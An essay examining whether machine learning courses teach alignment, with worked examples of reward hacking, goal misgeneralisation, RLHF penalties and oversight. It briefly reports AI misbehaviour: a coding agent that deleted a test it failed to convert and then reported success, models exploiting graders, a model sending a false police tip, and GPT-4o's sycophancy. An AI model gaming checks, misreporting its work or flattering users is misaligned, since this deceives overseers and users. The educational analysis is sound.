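# Whether machine learning education teaches the need for alignment

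## What alignment means and what would count as teaching it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programmers choose a measure of success and collect data, and an automatic procedure adjusts a system until it does well on that measure. The programmers do not write out the rules the system follows. Most AI models in use today are made this way, by people who learned machine learning from degree courses, textbooks, online courses, bootcamps and employers.

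Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody foresaw. Whether standard machine learning training conveys the need for alignment is a factual question. People often confuse it with two others: whether courses should cover alignment, and whether students who learn about it go on to build anything differently. The answers can differ. For example, a survey of syllabi might find no mention of alignment, but that would not show that lectures on it would have changed anyone's work.

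### How training works

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, write the function as f_θ, where θ stands for all the parameters. Developers assemble training data, D_train, and choose a scoring function, s(f_θ, D_train), which measures how well the model does on those data. This score is the objective. For a spam filter, it could be the share of messages the filter labels correctly. A computer then repeatedly changes θ in small steps that improve the score. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment, and the score is the sum of the rewards and penalties its actions bring.

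The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chatbot's language model first learns patterns from a very large body of data (pre-training), and developers then refine its behaviour (post-training). One common post-training technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly.

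Developers express what they want in this procedure mainly through their choice of score and their choice of data, and alignment can fail at either.

### When the score is wrong

Suppose a cleaning robot's score is one point for each unit of dirt it collects. A room holds 20 units. The robot picks up all of them and earns 20 points, and the owner has a clean floor. So far the score and the owner agree. But there is another routine available, which is to empty the dust bag onto the floor and collect the dirt again. At 5 units a minute this brings in 5 × 60 = 300 further points over an hour. The total is 320, sixteen times the reward for simply cleaning the room, and the floor is dirty. A procedure that looks for high scores will prefer the second routine if it ever comes across it. (The robot is a textbook example: Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had it carry in a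 load of dirt each morning, and the later chapter *Intelligent Agents* has the dumping version.)

Dirt collected is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants. The gap between the two is a specification failure, and it means that a high score does not guarantee a good result. Reward hacking is behaviour that exploits the gap, when a system scores highly in a way its designers did not want. The distinction matters because a flawed objective can stay in a system for a long time without doing harm, as long as the system never finds the loophole. But according to Bengio and colleagues, early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviours that the feedback mistakenly rewards.

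The obvious repair is to penalize dumping. With a penalty of p points per unit dumped, the routine earns 5(1 − p) points a minute, so a penalty of half a point still allows a gain of 150 points an hour, and a penalty of one point removes the gain. This works only if the robot's sensors catch every dump, and it doesn't cover other messes, such as dirt from a flowerpot the robot knocks over. Changing what the score measures works better. Suppose the room has 20 squares with one unit of dirt on each, and the robot gets one point per clean square at a check every minute. Once the floor is clean, leaving it alone for an hour earns 20 × 60 = 1,200 points. A robot that has five squares dirty at every check earns 15 × 60 = 900. Dumping therefore lowers the hourly score by 300 points, whereas under the old score it added 300. Steady mediocre cleaning and energetic cleaning with long breaks can still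 get the same average score, though the owner may well care which it is.

With language models, the proxy is often someone's approval. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but not better at giving correct answers.

### When the score is right and the system learns something else

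The second kind of failure is harder to foresee because nothing is wrong with the objective. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the agent received the reward if and only if it collected the coin. But the agent had learned to go to the end of the level, which nobody could have distinguished from collecting the coin on the training data.

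This is goal misgeneralisation. In the notation above, two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, can score equally well on D_train but behave differently on new data. Because their scores are equal, which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance factors such as its random starting values.

Shah and colleagues built several cases to study this. In one, an agent on a grid earns a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" did about equally well. When they ran the agent for 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on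 100-step episodes, which had therefore seen a grid without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. More varied training fixed the problem here, but this fix depends on someone guessing which variety is missing.

The same thing can happen without training in the usual sense. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, in which the model asks for each value before answering. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?"

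Goal misgeneralisation covers only competent behaviour, so a robot that freezes in an unfamiliar room doesn't count. It has failed to generalise, but it isn't pursuing anything. A "goal" here is a description that fits the system's behaviour, and using the word doesn't imply that the system has a desire or any inner representation of an aim. Specialists call getting the objective right "outer alignment" and getting the system to learn that objective "inner alignment", and both can fail in the same system.

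### Oversight

Developers cannot rule out either failure in advance, so people need oversight, which is the ability to check, correct and stop a system. This includes oversight of tasks they cannot easily judge, where it is most difficult. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. A programmer who read only that report would have had no reason to look further. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to help with such cases, for example by having some AI systems check the work of others.

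The problem also affects people who never chose to use the system. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, sent a Philadelphia police site a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the tip ended up in spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, all of which the company judged to have had minimal real-world impact.

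### Alignment, AI safety and AI ethics

Alignment is part of AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause unintended or catastrophic harm and how to prevent it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) groups alignment with robustness to unfamiliar conditions, safe exploration and reliable oversight. Bengio and colleagues also include harm from malicious misuse in AI safety. By their definition, a chatbot that writes working malware for a criminal is a safety problem, even though it has done what its user intended. Whether it is also misaligned depends on whose intentions count. They say this varies with context and could mean developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

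*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that the AI field has conflated alignment and safety, and that safety engineers have good reason to separate what a system must do from what it must not cause. For example, a robot could clean exactly as its owner wishes and still trip visitors with its cable. The objection seems right about engineering, but it matters less for reading syllabi, because teachers who cover alignment mostly do so under the heading of AI safety.

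AI ethics developed separately from AI safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s and describes ethics as centered on fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability, with particular attention to the people whom AI systems affect. When a system is harmful, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethicists are more likely to ask whose values the objective represented. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) classified 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The division is less sharp than that figure implies, because the same method classified 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed. There is still bad feeling between the camps. Critics of safety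 research say that it draws money and attention away from harms already happening, and critics of ethics research say that its recommendations are too vague to build into a system.

Ethics and safety overlap. Roytburg and Miller pair transparency in ethics with interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) in safety, and accountability with oversight. A single problem can also belong to both subjects. For example, developers might train a hiring model to predict which applicants past managers would have chosen. Past choices are a proxy for ability, so this is a specification failure, and if the managers were prejudiced, it is also a fairness problem. Unlike a class on privacy law, a class that explains how the choice of target produced the unfair result has taught some alignment, whatever the course is called.

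### Five levels of teaching

Teaching counts as alignment teaching if it deals with how an objective can differ from what people want, how a system can learn the wrong goal from good feedback, or how people can check and correct a system. It can be anything from a passing remark to a compulsory examination. The scale below distinguishes these levels, using the cleaning robot as the example.

| Level | What it takes | Example |
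|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | The problem comes up briefly | A slide notes that the robot can dump dirt and collect it again |
| Explained | The teacher shows how the failure arises | A lecture works through the 320 points |
| Practised | Students deal with the failure themselves | Students train the robot, find the loophole and redesign the score |
| Assessed | Marks depend on it | An exam gives a scoring rule and asks how a robot could satisfy it with a dirty floor |
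| Required of all | No student can finish the programme without it | The exam belongs to a compulsory course |

Courses do not always fit a single level. The University of Washington's *Agents* (2022), a set of slides for an AI course, proposes one point per square cleaned, then has one line on the possibility of dumping dirt and cleaning it repeatedly, followed by a question about penalties. That is a mention, or a short explanation if the lecturer spent time on it, but we can't tell which from the slides. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group from a student organisation at MIT, clearly reaches the second level, with separate sessions on outer alignment (including RLHF), inner alignment, and control and oversight. It assigns no work outside the meetings, so it does not formally reach a higher level, although a good small-group discussion may well teach more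 than a graded quiz.

Practice is the easiest level to misread. In Bowdoin College's *CS370 Program 1* (2000), students wrote a vacuuming agent that earned 100 points for each piece of dirt, lost one point per action and lost 1,000 if it shut off away from its home location. They were told to "try to get a good score on the performance criterion". This gave them practice in optimising a measure. It would also be practice in alignment if they had to ask whether an agent could get a good score and leave the owner worse off.

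Teaching counts as "required of all" if it meets the standard for "assessed", the level before it, and every student must take it. A compulsory course in which a lecturer brings up reward hacking once is still only a mention. A demanding elective with a graded project counts only as "assessed", because students can graduate without taking it.

People who accept these definitions still disagree about whether and how to teach alignment. Some think ordinary machine learning courses already teach it under older names, such as generalisation and reward design. Others want it taught explicitly in the technical core, alongside the methods whose failures it describes. Some would teach it as part of ethics, either in a standalone course or in sessions within technical courses. There is also a case for leaving it to electives, independent programmes and employers instead of making it compulsory. Those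 who look to older engineering professions expect little to change until accreditation (an outside body's certification of a degree) or licensure (a legal permit to practise) requires it. Sceptics doubt that teaching alignment in any form changes what graduates build.

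## The case that ordinary machine learning courses already teach it

A machine learning teacher could fairly object that alignment is a new name for things good courses have covered for years. In the first few weeks, students learn that a high score on the training data proves very little. They also learn that a model can fail when the data it is used on differ from its training data. In reinforcement learning, they see agents do whatever is rewarded, and a course on language models covers post-training and some of the ways it goes wrong. The teacher might say that students who understand all this already know why a system can pursue the wrong objective, so a separate lecture on alignment would only repeat it.

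Several current courses support this better than a search for the word in their syllabi would suggest.

### Older names for the same problem

In the evaluation lecture of CS224N, a course on language processing with deep learning, Stanford (2025) warned students that models can end up "learning the dataset" rather than the task. The example was MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. A model can do well on MNLI and still be bad at inference.

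Reinforcement learning courses come closer to alignment. Stanford's *Conservative Offline RL and Reward Learning* (2025), a lecture from the deep reinforcement learning course CS224R, starts with agents that learn from a fixed batch of recorded experience. Such an agent estimates how much reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. Its estimates for actions missing from the data are guesses, so it tends to pick actions whose reward it has overestimated. In their homework, students implement a method that lowers these estimates. The exercise takes the reward itself as correct, but students do have to write code that deals with an optimiser's tendency to select overestimated actions.

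The lecture then turns to where rewards come from, and its first takeaway is that "Rewards can't be taken for granted!" A computer game supplies a score, but developers in robotics, dialogue and driving often have to use a proxy. Suppose a robot has to put a pencil case behind a notebook. The developers collect examples of success and failure, train a classifier to tell them apart, and use its output as the reward. The robot may then find a strange arrangement that the classifier has never seen and wrongly accepts. One repair is to keep adding the states the robot visits to the examples of failure. Some of those states may be real successes, but if half of every training batch consists of known successes, the classifier still gives a real success a probability of at least one half. In one robotics experiment, a policy trained with a learned classifier succeeded 62% of the time, compared with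 26% for direct imitation of the same 50 demonstrations.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) goes further. These course notes on Markov decision processes, the mathematical framework behind reinforcement learning, include a theorem that a slight error in the reward can produce the worst possible behaviour. The example has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a reward of M. The agent can reach the goal only through the stepping stone, and afterwards it returns to the ordinary state for a long wait. Suppose the designer, knowing that the stepping stone leads to the goal, gives it a small reward of M/20.

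Suppose M is 20 and a full round takes 100 steps, nearly all of them waiting. An agent that keeps going round earns 20 − 1 = 19 true points per round, or 0.19 a step, and 20 + 1 = 21 points per round, or 0.21 a step, under the designer's reward. But an agent that stays on the stepping stone collects 1 point a step under the designer's reward, so training will favour this behaviour even though its true reward is −1 a step, the lowest available. Van Roy describes the same mistake in a real experiment, in which researchers learned a reward for *Montezuma's Revenge* from people's choices between clips of play. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and it got stuck on the top rung.

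The notes also discuss how people could oversee behaviour that is too long or complicated for them to compare unaided. One AI system could make the choice and give a short reason for a person to accept or reject, or two systems could debate it. This is alignment teaching, although the course title doesn't suggest it.

### What the language-model courses add

Language-model courses have to explain why anyone trains a model further once it can predict text. Yang (2026), in *Lecture 7*, the post-training lecture of CS224N, answers that predicting text and satisfying people are different objectives. People's judgements are expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. RLHF then maximises

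R(s) = RM(s) − β log [p_RL(s) / p_PT(s)]

where s is an answer, RM(s) is the reward model's score for it, and p_RL and p_PT are the probabilities of that answer after and before this stage of training. The last term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and β sets its strength.

The penalty is there because the reward model is unreliable, and how much it protects depends on β. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(RM(s)/β) and rescales. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model overrates one by a single point. The overrated answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. The penalty can therefore limit how much a faulty score changes the policy, but it doesn't correct the score.

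Yang planned 5 of the lecture's 75 minutes for the limitations of reinforcement learning and reward models, and 25 for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Those five minutes cover reward hacking, and chatbots that make things up because their training rewards answers that seem authoritative, whether or not they are true. The lecture covers these problems somewhat more than that, because the mismatch between objectives motivates the whole lecture and later slides deal with biased raters. At Stanford, four assignments count for 48% of the mark, a final project for 49% and participation for 3%. The default project is to build a small version of GPT-2, though students could propose one on reward hacking instead.

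Stanford's CS336, in which students build a language model from scratch, ends with an assignment called "Alignment and Reasoning RL". In the required part, students train a model to reason through mathematics problems. Methods of "safety alignment" such as DPO are in an optional second part. In 2025, Stanford also described the part on human preferences as "entirely optional". Like Bowdoin's vacuum-cleaner exercise, the required part gives students practice in raising a score. Some may discover by chance that their model is getting credit for a bad answer, and learn a good deal from it.

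CS234, Stanford's other reinforcement learning course, has lectures explicitly on alignment. Hu (2026), in *Value Alignment*, asks students whether an agent should follow what its user intends, what the user prefers, what is in the user's interest or what is morally right. One example is an agent that buys concert tickets at the best price. If everyone has one, prices may spike even if each agent serves its owner faithfully. Hu also covers moral "reward hacking", where a badly specified moral principle recommends surprising bad behaviour. Stanford's draft timetable lists a session called "Alignment, Impacts" in the last week of classes, after the midterm and the quiz.

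In another university course, students doing the *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* (2026) post-train a small language model and then analyse "where alignment helps, where it hurts, and why".

| Teaching | What students do or hear | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Yang's lecture in CS224N | Objective mismatch throughout; reward hacking briefly | Explained |
| Reward lectures in CS224R | How a policy exploits a learned reward, and a repair | Explained, and within the scope of an exam |
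| Hu's lecture in CS234 | Whose wishes to align to; moral reward hacking | Explained |
| Van Roy's notes | A theorem on faulty rewards; limits of RLHF; oversight | Explained, in the most depth |
| Last assignment in CS336 | Raising a model's score on mathematics; safety methods optional | Mentioned, or practised by those who take the optional part |
| CSE 5525 default project | Post-training, then analysis of its good and bad effects | Practised |

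The CS224R grade is uncertain because the exam may not test how a reward can go wrong. According to Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the exam counts for 25% and covers everything up to 8 May, including reward learning and preference optimisation. None of the courses reaches "required of all" through its content alone, because that depends on degree rules.

A bigger limit on this evidence is that CS224R requires an earlier machine learning course and CS336 expects students to have taken one. Someone who stops after the first course, as many working programmers presumably do, learns about misleading scores mainly through the held-out test set.

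### What a test set can and cannot detect

A held-out test set is a portion of the data that developers keep out of training and use to score the finished model. Its usefulness is easier to judge if we split the gap between the training score and what people really want:

training score − true value = (training score − test score) + (test score − true value)

The first bracket is overfitting, in which a model has memorised peculiarities of its training data, and the test set measures it. The second bracket is the fault in the metric. More held-out data won't reveal this fault, because the same metric produces both the training and test scores. The hiring model's test set, like its training data, consists of past managers' choices, so a model that has learned their prejudices perfectly will get full marks.

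Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on RLHF, makes this distinction explicit. An over-optimised model gets better at its proxy, even on validation data, while the proxy and the goal diverge. Lambert calls this "a measurement/metric problem" rather than a failure to generalise.

A small calculation shows how large the undetected part can be. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Each candidate's proxy score is S = V + E, where V is its true value and E is an error. V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

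S then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the winner's proxy score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. V and E contribute equally to the variation in S, so the expected true value of a candidate with score S is S/2. On average, then, the winner's score consists of about 2.3 of true value and 2.3 of error.

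Now the developer scores the winner on fresh data with the same metric, and it gets about 4.6 again, so there is no gap to notice. This assumes that the error belongs to the candidate. For instance, a metric that overrates long answers will overrate a long-winded model every time. If E were just luck in one sample of data, a fresh sample would bring a new error averaging zero, the score would drop to about 2.3, and the developer would see the gap.

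The developer's winner is far better than average, as a defender of ordinary courses could point out, even though choosing directly on true value would have given 3.24. Searching harder also helps, since the best of a million candidates averages about 6.9 on the proxy and 3.4 in true value. Both results depend on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Errors with heavy tails change the outcome. If they follow a Cauchy distribution, for example, half are still smaller than 1 in size, but about one candidate in 1,000 has an error above 318. The winning score is then typically around 460, while the winner's expected true value is less than 0.01, which is hardly better than picking a model at random. A larger search brings that expected value even closer to zero. If the loophole itself does damage, as when the cleaning robot dumps its dirt, the winner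 can be worse than a random pick.

Real reward models can behave worse than the normal example, in which the expected true value never falls as the proxy rises. Lambert describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large reward model stood in for people's true preferences and smaller proxy models learned from its labels. As the researchers optimised against a proxy, its score kept climbing, but the large model's score rose and then fell. The fall began later and was gentler with larger proxies, so better measurement did help.

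Anthropic tried something closer to a test set. It split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised against one and scored the results with both. This can expose errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not a bias that both halves share, such as a preference for flattery.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update three days later because the model agreed with almost anything users told it. According to Lambert, the training had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Benchmark results looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers reported that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

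Good courses go beyond test sets. Yang tells students to check a reward model against held-out human judgements before using it. This separate measure can reveal faults that the reward model's own scores would hide. It cannot rule out strange answers that appear only once a model is trained to get high scores, or cases where the human judges are wrong. A student's notes on CS224R, Stanford's *Reward Learning*, record the warning that "rewards are optimized, not just predicted", which a first course built around prediction can easily leave out.

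### Alignment as the name of a training stage

Many language-model courses use "alignment" to mean a stage of training. Heintz (2026), in *Fine-tuning and Alignment*, a lecture at Linköping University, states that "Language models are not aligned with user intent", because they continue a text when the user wants them to follow an instruction. Yang has the same line, followed by "Finetuning to the rescue!" Vu (2026), in *Post-training (cont’d)*, presents an "AI alignment pipeline" of pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF. Slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison describe a reward model as a way to measure how "liked" an output is, and within two lines recommend using it to judge how good outputs are, which replaces the goal with a proxy.

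The label also changes over time. In 2025, Stanford called two of its CS336 lectures "Alignment - SFT/RLHF" and "Alignment - RL" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). A year later, the corresponding lectures were "Mid/post-training (SFT/RLHF)" and "Post-training - RLVR" (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). A count of titles would show less alignment teaching in 2026, even if the lectures had hardly changed.

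Those who think teaching the technique fails to convey the need can argue that students come to see alignment as a step a developer completes. Sharma (2026) gives them some support in *The Post-Training Frontier*. Sharma warns CS224R students that learned rewards are unreliable, then recommends training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and adds "Not easy to hack such problems". Sharma concedes that not everything is checkable, but a student who remembered only the recommendation would be too confident. Lambert tells students that models now exploit graders and test harnesses on this kind of task, and the coding agent did something similar outside training when it deleted a test it had failed to convert.

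The best reply is that students cannot properly understand RLHF without understanding why it is needed. Sharma writes down the plain goal of maximising the reward model's score, asks the class "Do you see any problems?", and only then introduces the penalty for drifting from the original model. There would be much less reason for that penalty if the reward were not faulty. After covering the pipeline, Vu presents a study in which training GPT-4 to write insecure code made it give harmful advice on other subjects. A University of Toronto slide lists misspecification and the difficulty of oversight among the problems of RLHF. A student who can derive how a proxy fails may well understand the danger better than one who has only heard warnings about it.

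The reply seems right about specification failure, at least for students who get as far as these courses. It is weaker on oversight, which Van Roy treats at some length but which is easy to miss in a lecture on how to run RLHF. It also assumes that students will apply the lesson to systems without a reward model, such as the hiring model, and asking them to implement RLHF doesn't test that. The CSE 5525 project comes closer to testing it, because a student who has to explain where alignment hurts needs a standard of "better" other than the score the model was trained on.

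## Whether alignment belongs in the technical core, in ethics teaching or outside the required curriculum

Many of the courses that explain how objectives go wrong are advanced, and plenty of people start work without taking them. Whether required courses should cover this material depends partly on whether alignment is a matter of building a system properly or of deciding whose interests it should serve.

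### Safety as part of competence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, thinks the phrase "making AI safe" is misleading because it suggests that AI systems arrive like an alien spaceship and that a separate group of people must then make them harmless. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said that developers should build systems to be safe from the start, and that "AI generally, not AI safety, but AI" would have to become more like aviation and nuclear power.

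Civil engineering, for example, has no separate group responsible for making bridges stay up, because staying up is part of what a bridge is. If a bridge collapses under ordinary traffic, its designers have failed as engineers, whatever their moral views.

Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), criticised what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and a machine optimises it. "It is simply bad engineering," he wrote. Together with the talk, this gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

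1. Building a system competently includes preventing the failures that the method of building makes likely.
2. AI developers usually give a system an objective and optimise it.
3. People cannot specify objectives completely and correctly for systems that act in the real world.
4. Optimising an incorrect objective can do harm, and more capable systems can do more of it.
5. So developers who ignore the possibility of an incorrect objective are building incompetently.
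6. Required technical courses should teach what competent building takes.
7. So they should teach how objectives go wrong and what developers can do about it.

The first five steps reconstruct Russell's view of the field. The last two extend it to education, and step 6 is open to doubt because engineers learn much of their trade at work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) supports that doubt. It argues that accidents often come from mistakes in specification, construction, integration or maintenance, which theoretical work on AI safety tends to neglect, and it recommends studying safety through real cases. A course could use such cases, but a lecture on faulty objectives wouldn't be enough.

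Step 2 also needs some revision. Russell says that large language models do not optimise a fixed objective in the way he first had in mind. Developers train them to imitate people, and he expects them to pick up human goals in the process and pursue those goals as their own. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade someone to marry it. RLHF then reintroduces an explicit objective. It would be safer to say that developers train systems on a stand-in for what they want, which may be a score or a large collection of human writing. The rest of the argument still holds with this change.

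A more serious weakness of the comparison with bridges is that developers have no good figures for the gap between a proxy and what people want. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes how a bridge designer can simulate many variants of a bridge and require the force on each part of each steel beam to stay below the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor of, say, three. If a part would fail at 300 units of force, no simulation may put more than 100 on it. This method relies on good figures for how much the strength of the beams varies, which steel manufacturers can usually provide. According to the paper, the feedback loops in a complex AI system are also likely to be harder to handle than those around a bridge, especially if the system learns by interacting with people.

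*Safe AI* (2022) states that engineers lack an adequate framework for designing the next generation of safety-related AI systems. It proposes one in which they would measure a system's many uncertainties and make an explicit written case for its safety. It also says that engineers can already drop the AI component and return to a well-understood control technique when making the AI version safe would cost too much. A machine learning course could teach that lesson now, and it would probably be useful, though unusual in such a course.

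### Teaching it with ethics

Many computing educators start from the harm that software does to people, and they too want to discuss it in technical courses. Amruth Kumar, a professor at Ramapo College, co-chaired the steering committee for CS2023, the computer science curriculum guidelines from the professional bodies ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI. He told Hurley in the interview *Why Prof. Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics 'unavoidable' in computer science* that the 2013 guidelines had treated ethics as "a silo by itself". He wants database teachers to discuss privacy and graphics teachers to discuss credit for the people who made the original images. He thinks students who like technology and would rather skip such questions should not be able to.

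Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020), in *More Than "If Time Allows"*, make a similar case for AI courses. Their title comes from a technical course that listed ethics as a topic for discussion "if time allows". They argue that giving ethics a planned place in the course signals to students that it is "part of the technical practice of doing AI", a view close to Russell's on safety. A teacher following Russell's argument would use the time to discuss whether the objective matches what people intended. Garrett and colleagues also want students to consider where a system will operate, such as in a court or a hospital, and they worry that technical courses reduce bias and privacy to mathematics.

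Some critics fear that a focus on alignment would draw attention to speculative risks and away from harms that people already suffer. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to researchers and organisations that in effect equate AI safety with worries about artificial general intelligence and justify it by the possibility of civilisational collapse. It argues that this sidelines bias, misinformation, privacy harms and environmental damage, which are equally part of AI safety. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar concerns in its coverage of a poll that asked AI researchers about human extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam who answered the poll and later regretted it, called such vague scenarios a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent issues. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that some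 people in AI think the focus on existential risk comes at the expense of other issues. Katja Grace, who co-led the poll, replied that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful".

These critics were talking about research, regulation and public debate. In a course, displacement depends on which hours alignment takes. Giving it one of a course's two ethics sessions would halve the time for bias and surveillance, but taking twenty minutes from a lecture on optimisation would leave that time unchanged. Grace's reply is therefore too simple for a fixed timetable, but the fear of displacement is also a reason to put alignment in the technical core. There was little sign of displacement in the 31 standalone AI ethics courses that Garrett and colleagues examined. Bias appeared in 87% of the syllabi, and the future of AI, including superintelligence, in 26%. Those syllabi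 predate ChatGPT, so the balance may have changed.

### Whether one analysis covers both kinds of harm

Russell would answer the critics that present and future harms have a common cause. In the 2019 article, he applies the same analysis to superintelligent machines and to social media algorithms that learn to maximise clicks by manipulating people's preferences. According to an introduction to his ideas from the podcast 80,000 Hours, an algorithm could get more clicks by recommending what users like, but also by changing users until they are easier to predict.

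Suppose a user clicks on 40% of a varied set of recommended videos, so 1,000 recommendations bring 400 clicks. Suppose also that the user clicks on only 20% of extreme political videos at first, but on 60% after the first 200 have changed the user's tastes. Recommending 1,000 of these videos then brings 40 + 480 = 520 clicks. An algorithm that maximized only the next click would not start recommending them, because 20% is less than 40%. An algorithm that learned from long-run totals could well do so, although nobody had designed it to change anyone's politics. It is less certain how much real recommender systems have done this. Russell writes of "disastrous consequences for democratic systems", while the podcast's introduction says only that the algorithms may have caused a lot of damage.

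The same analysis often applies to bias, as it did with the hiring model. Kumar's example is facial recognition that works poorly on non-Caucasian faces because nobody trained it on them. If 95% of the faces in a test set are white, a system that gets 99% of those right and 30% of the others wrong still scores 97.55% overall. If developers wanted a product that worked for everybody, average accuracy on this test set was a poor proxy, and a student who understands specification failure can see why.

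Surveillance is different because the system can do what its user intends and still be objectionable, like the chatbot that writes malware on request. A government might use facial recognition to follow its critics and identify every one of them correctly. Repairing the objective would only make the system better at following people. To criticise it, a student has to ask whether anyone should build it and who had a say in the decision. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* similarly calls for many stakeholders, rather than a small group of developers and entrepreneurs, to help decide the safety requirements for AI in sensitive areas and public spaces. The case would become an alignment problem again if the wishes of the people being watched also counted, but the class would then be discussing whose wishes matter, the question an ethics teacher would have started with.

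Weidinger and colleagues unite the subjects in another way, by placing AI ethics and AI safety within a wider discipline of safety engineering that covers social as well as technical causes of harm. *What Is AI Safety?* argues that this would exclude some projects that belong to AI safety if the field covers harm from AI in general. For a course designer, the wrong-objective analysis seems to justify teaching recommender systems, biased classifiers and misbehaving agents together, but it doesn't justify dropping the ethics sessions.

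### Reasons to keep it out of required courses

The most practical objection is that courses are full. Garrett and colleagues note that teachers of technical AI courses may have "simply too much material to cover", and suggest building social questions into assignments that students already do. This should work well for specification failures. Bowdoin's vacuum-cleaner exercise, for instance, has no question about loopholes. Adding one would take no lecture time, though someone would have to write it and mark the answers. Oversight is harder to add this way, since students would need a system whose work they cannot easily judge.

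Teaching alignment in an elective avoids having to choose between the technical core and ethics teaching. In *Beyond Prompting*, Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) call AI safety education "a core competency", distinct from AI ethics but complementary to it. But the course they developed in Japan is a graduate elective, which 35 students took in 2024. They may have made it an elective simply because that was the quickest way to start.

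A second objection is that the subject is too unsettled for a compulsory exam. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) called AI safety a nascent research community that still faced debates over whether and when its concerns would materialize. Van Erven similarly complained that the poll dwelt on extinction without specifying a mechanism. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known teachers of machine learning, once compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive, and that nobody would wait until 2068 to prepare for an asteroid due in 2069. Ng's comparison also doesn't apply to failures that have already happened, such as coding agents misreporting their work.

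Russell concedes part of the objection. He wants to replace the standard model with assistance games, in which a machine tries to serve a person's interests while being uncertain what they are. In the 2024 talk, he said nobody should throw away ChatGPT for such a system yet. But the idea is clear enough to examine. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a machine's user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the machine goes ahead, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it asks first, and the user knows the answer and stops it when necessary, the expected value is 6, so the machine does better by letting the user switch it off.

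If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, the value of asking falls to 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. Asking is still better than going ahead as long as e is below 0.4. A machine that is certain the action is worth 10 has no such reason to ask, because with a user who is wrong one time in ten, the expected value is 9 for asking and 10 for going ahead. A student could work this out in an exam but could not find e for real people, whose mistakes are neither random nor independent of what the machine tells them. Russell lists human irrationality among the problems that still need work.

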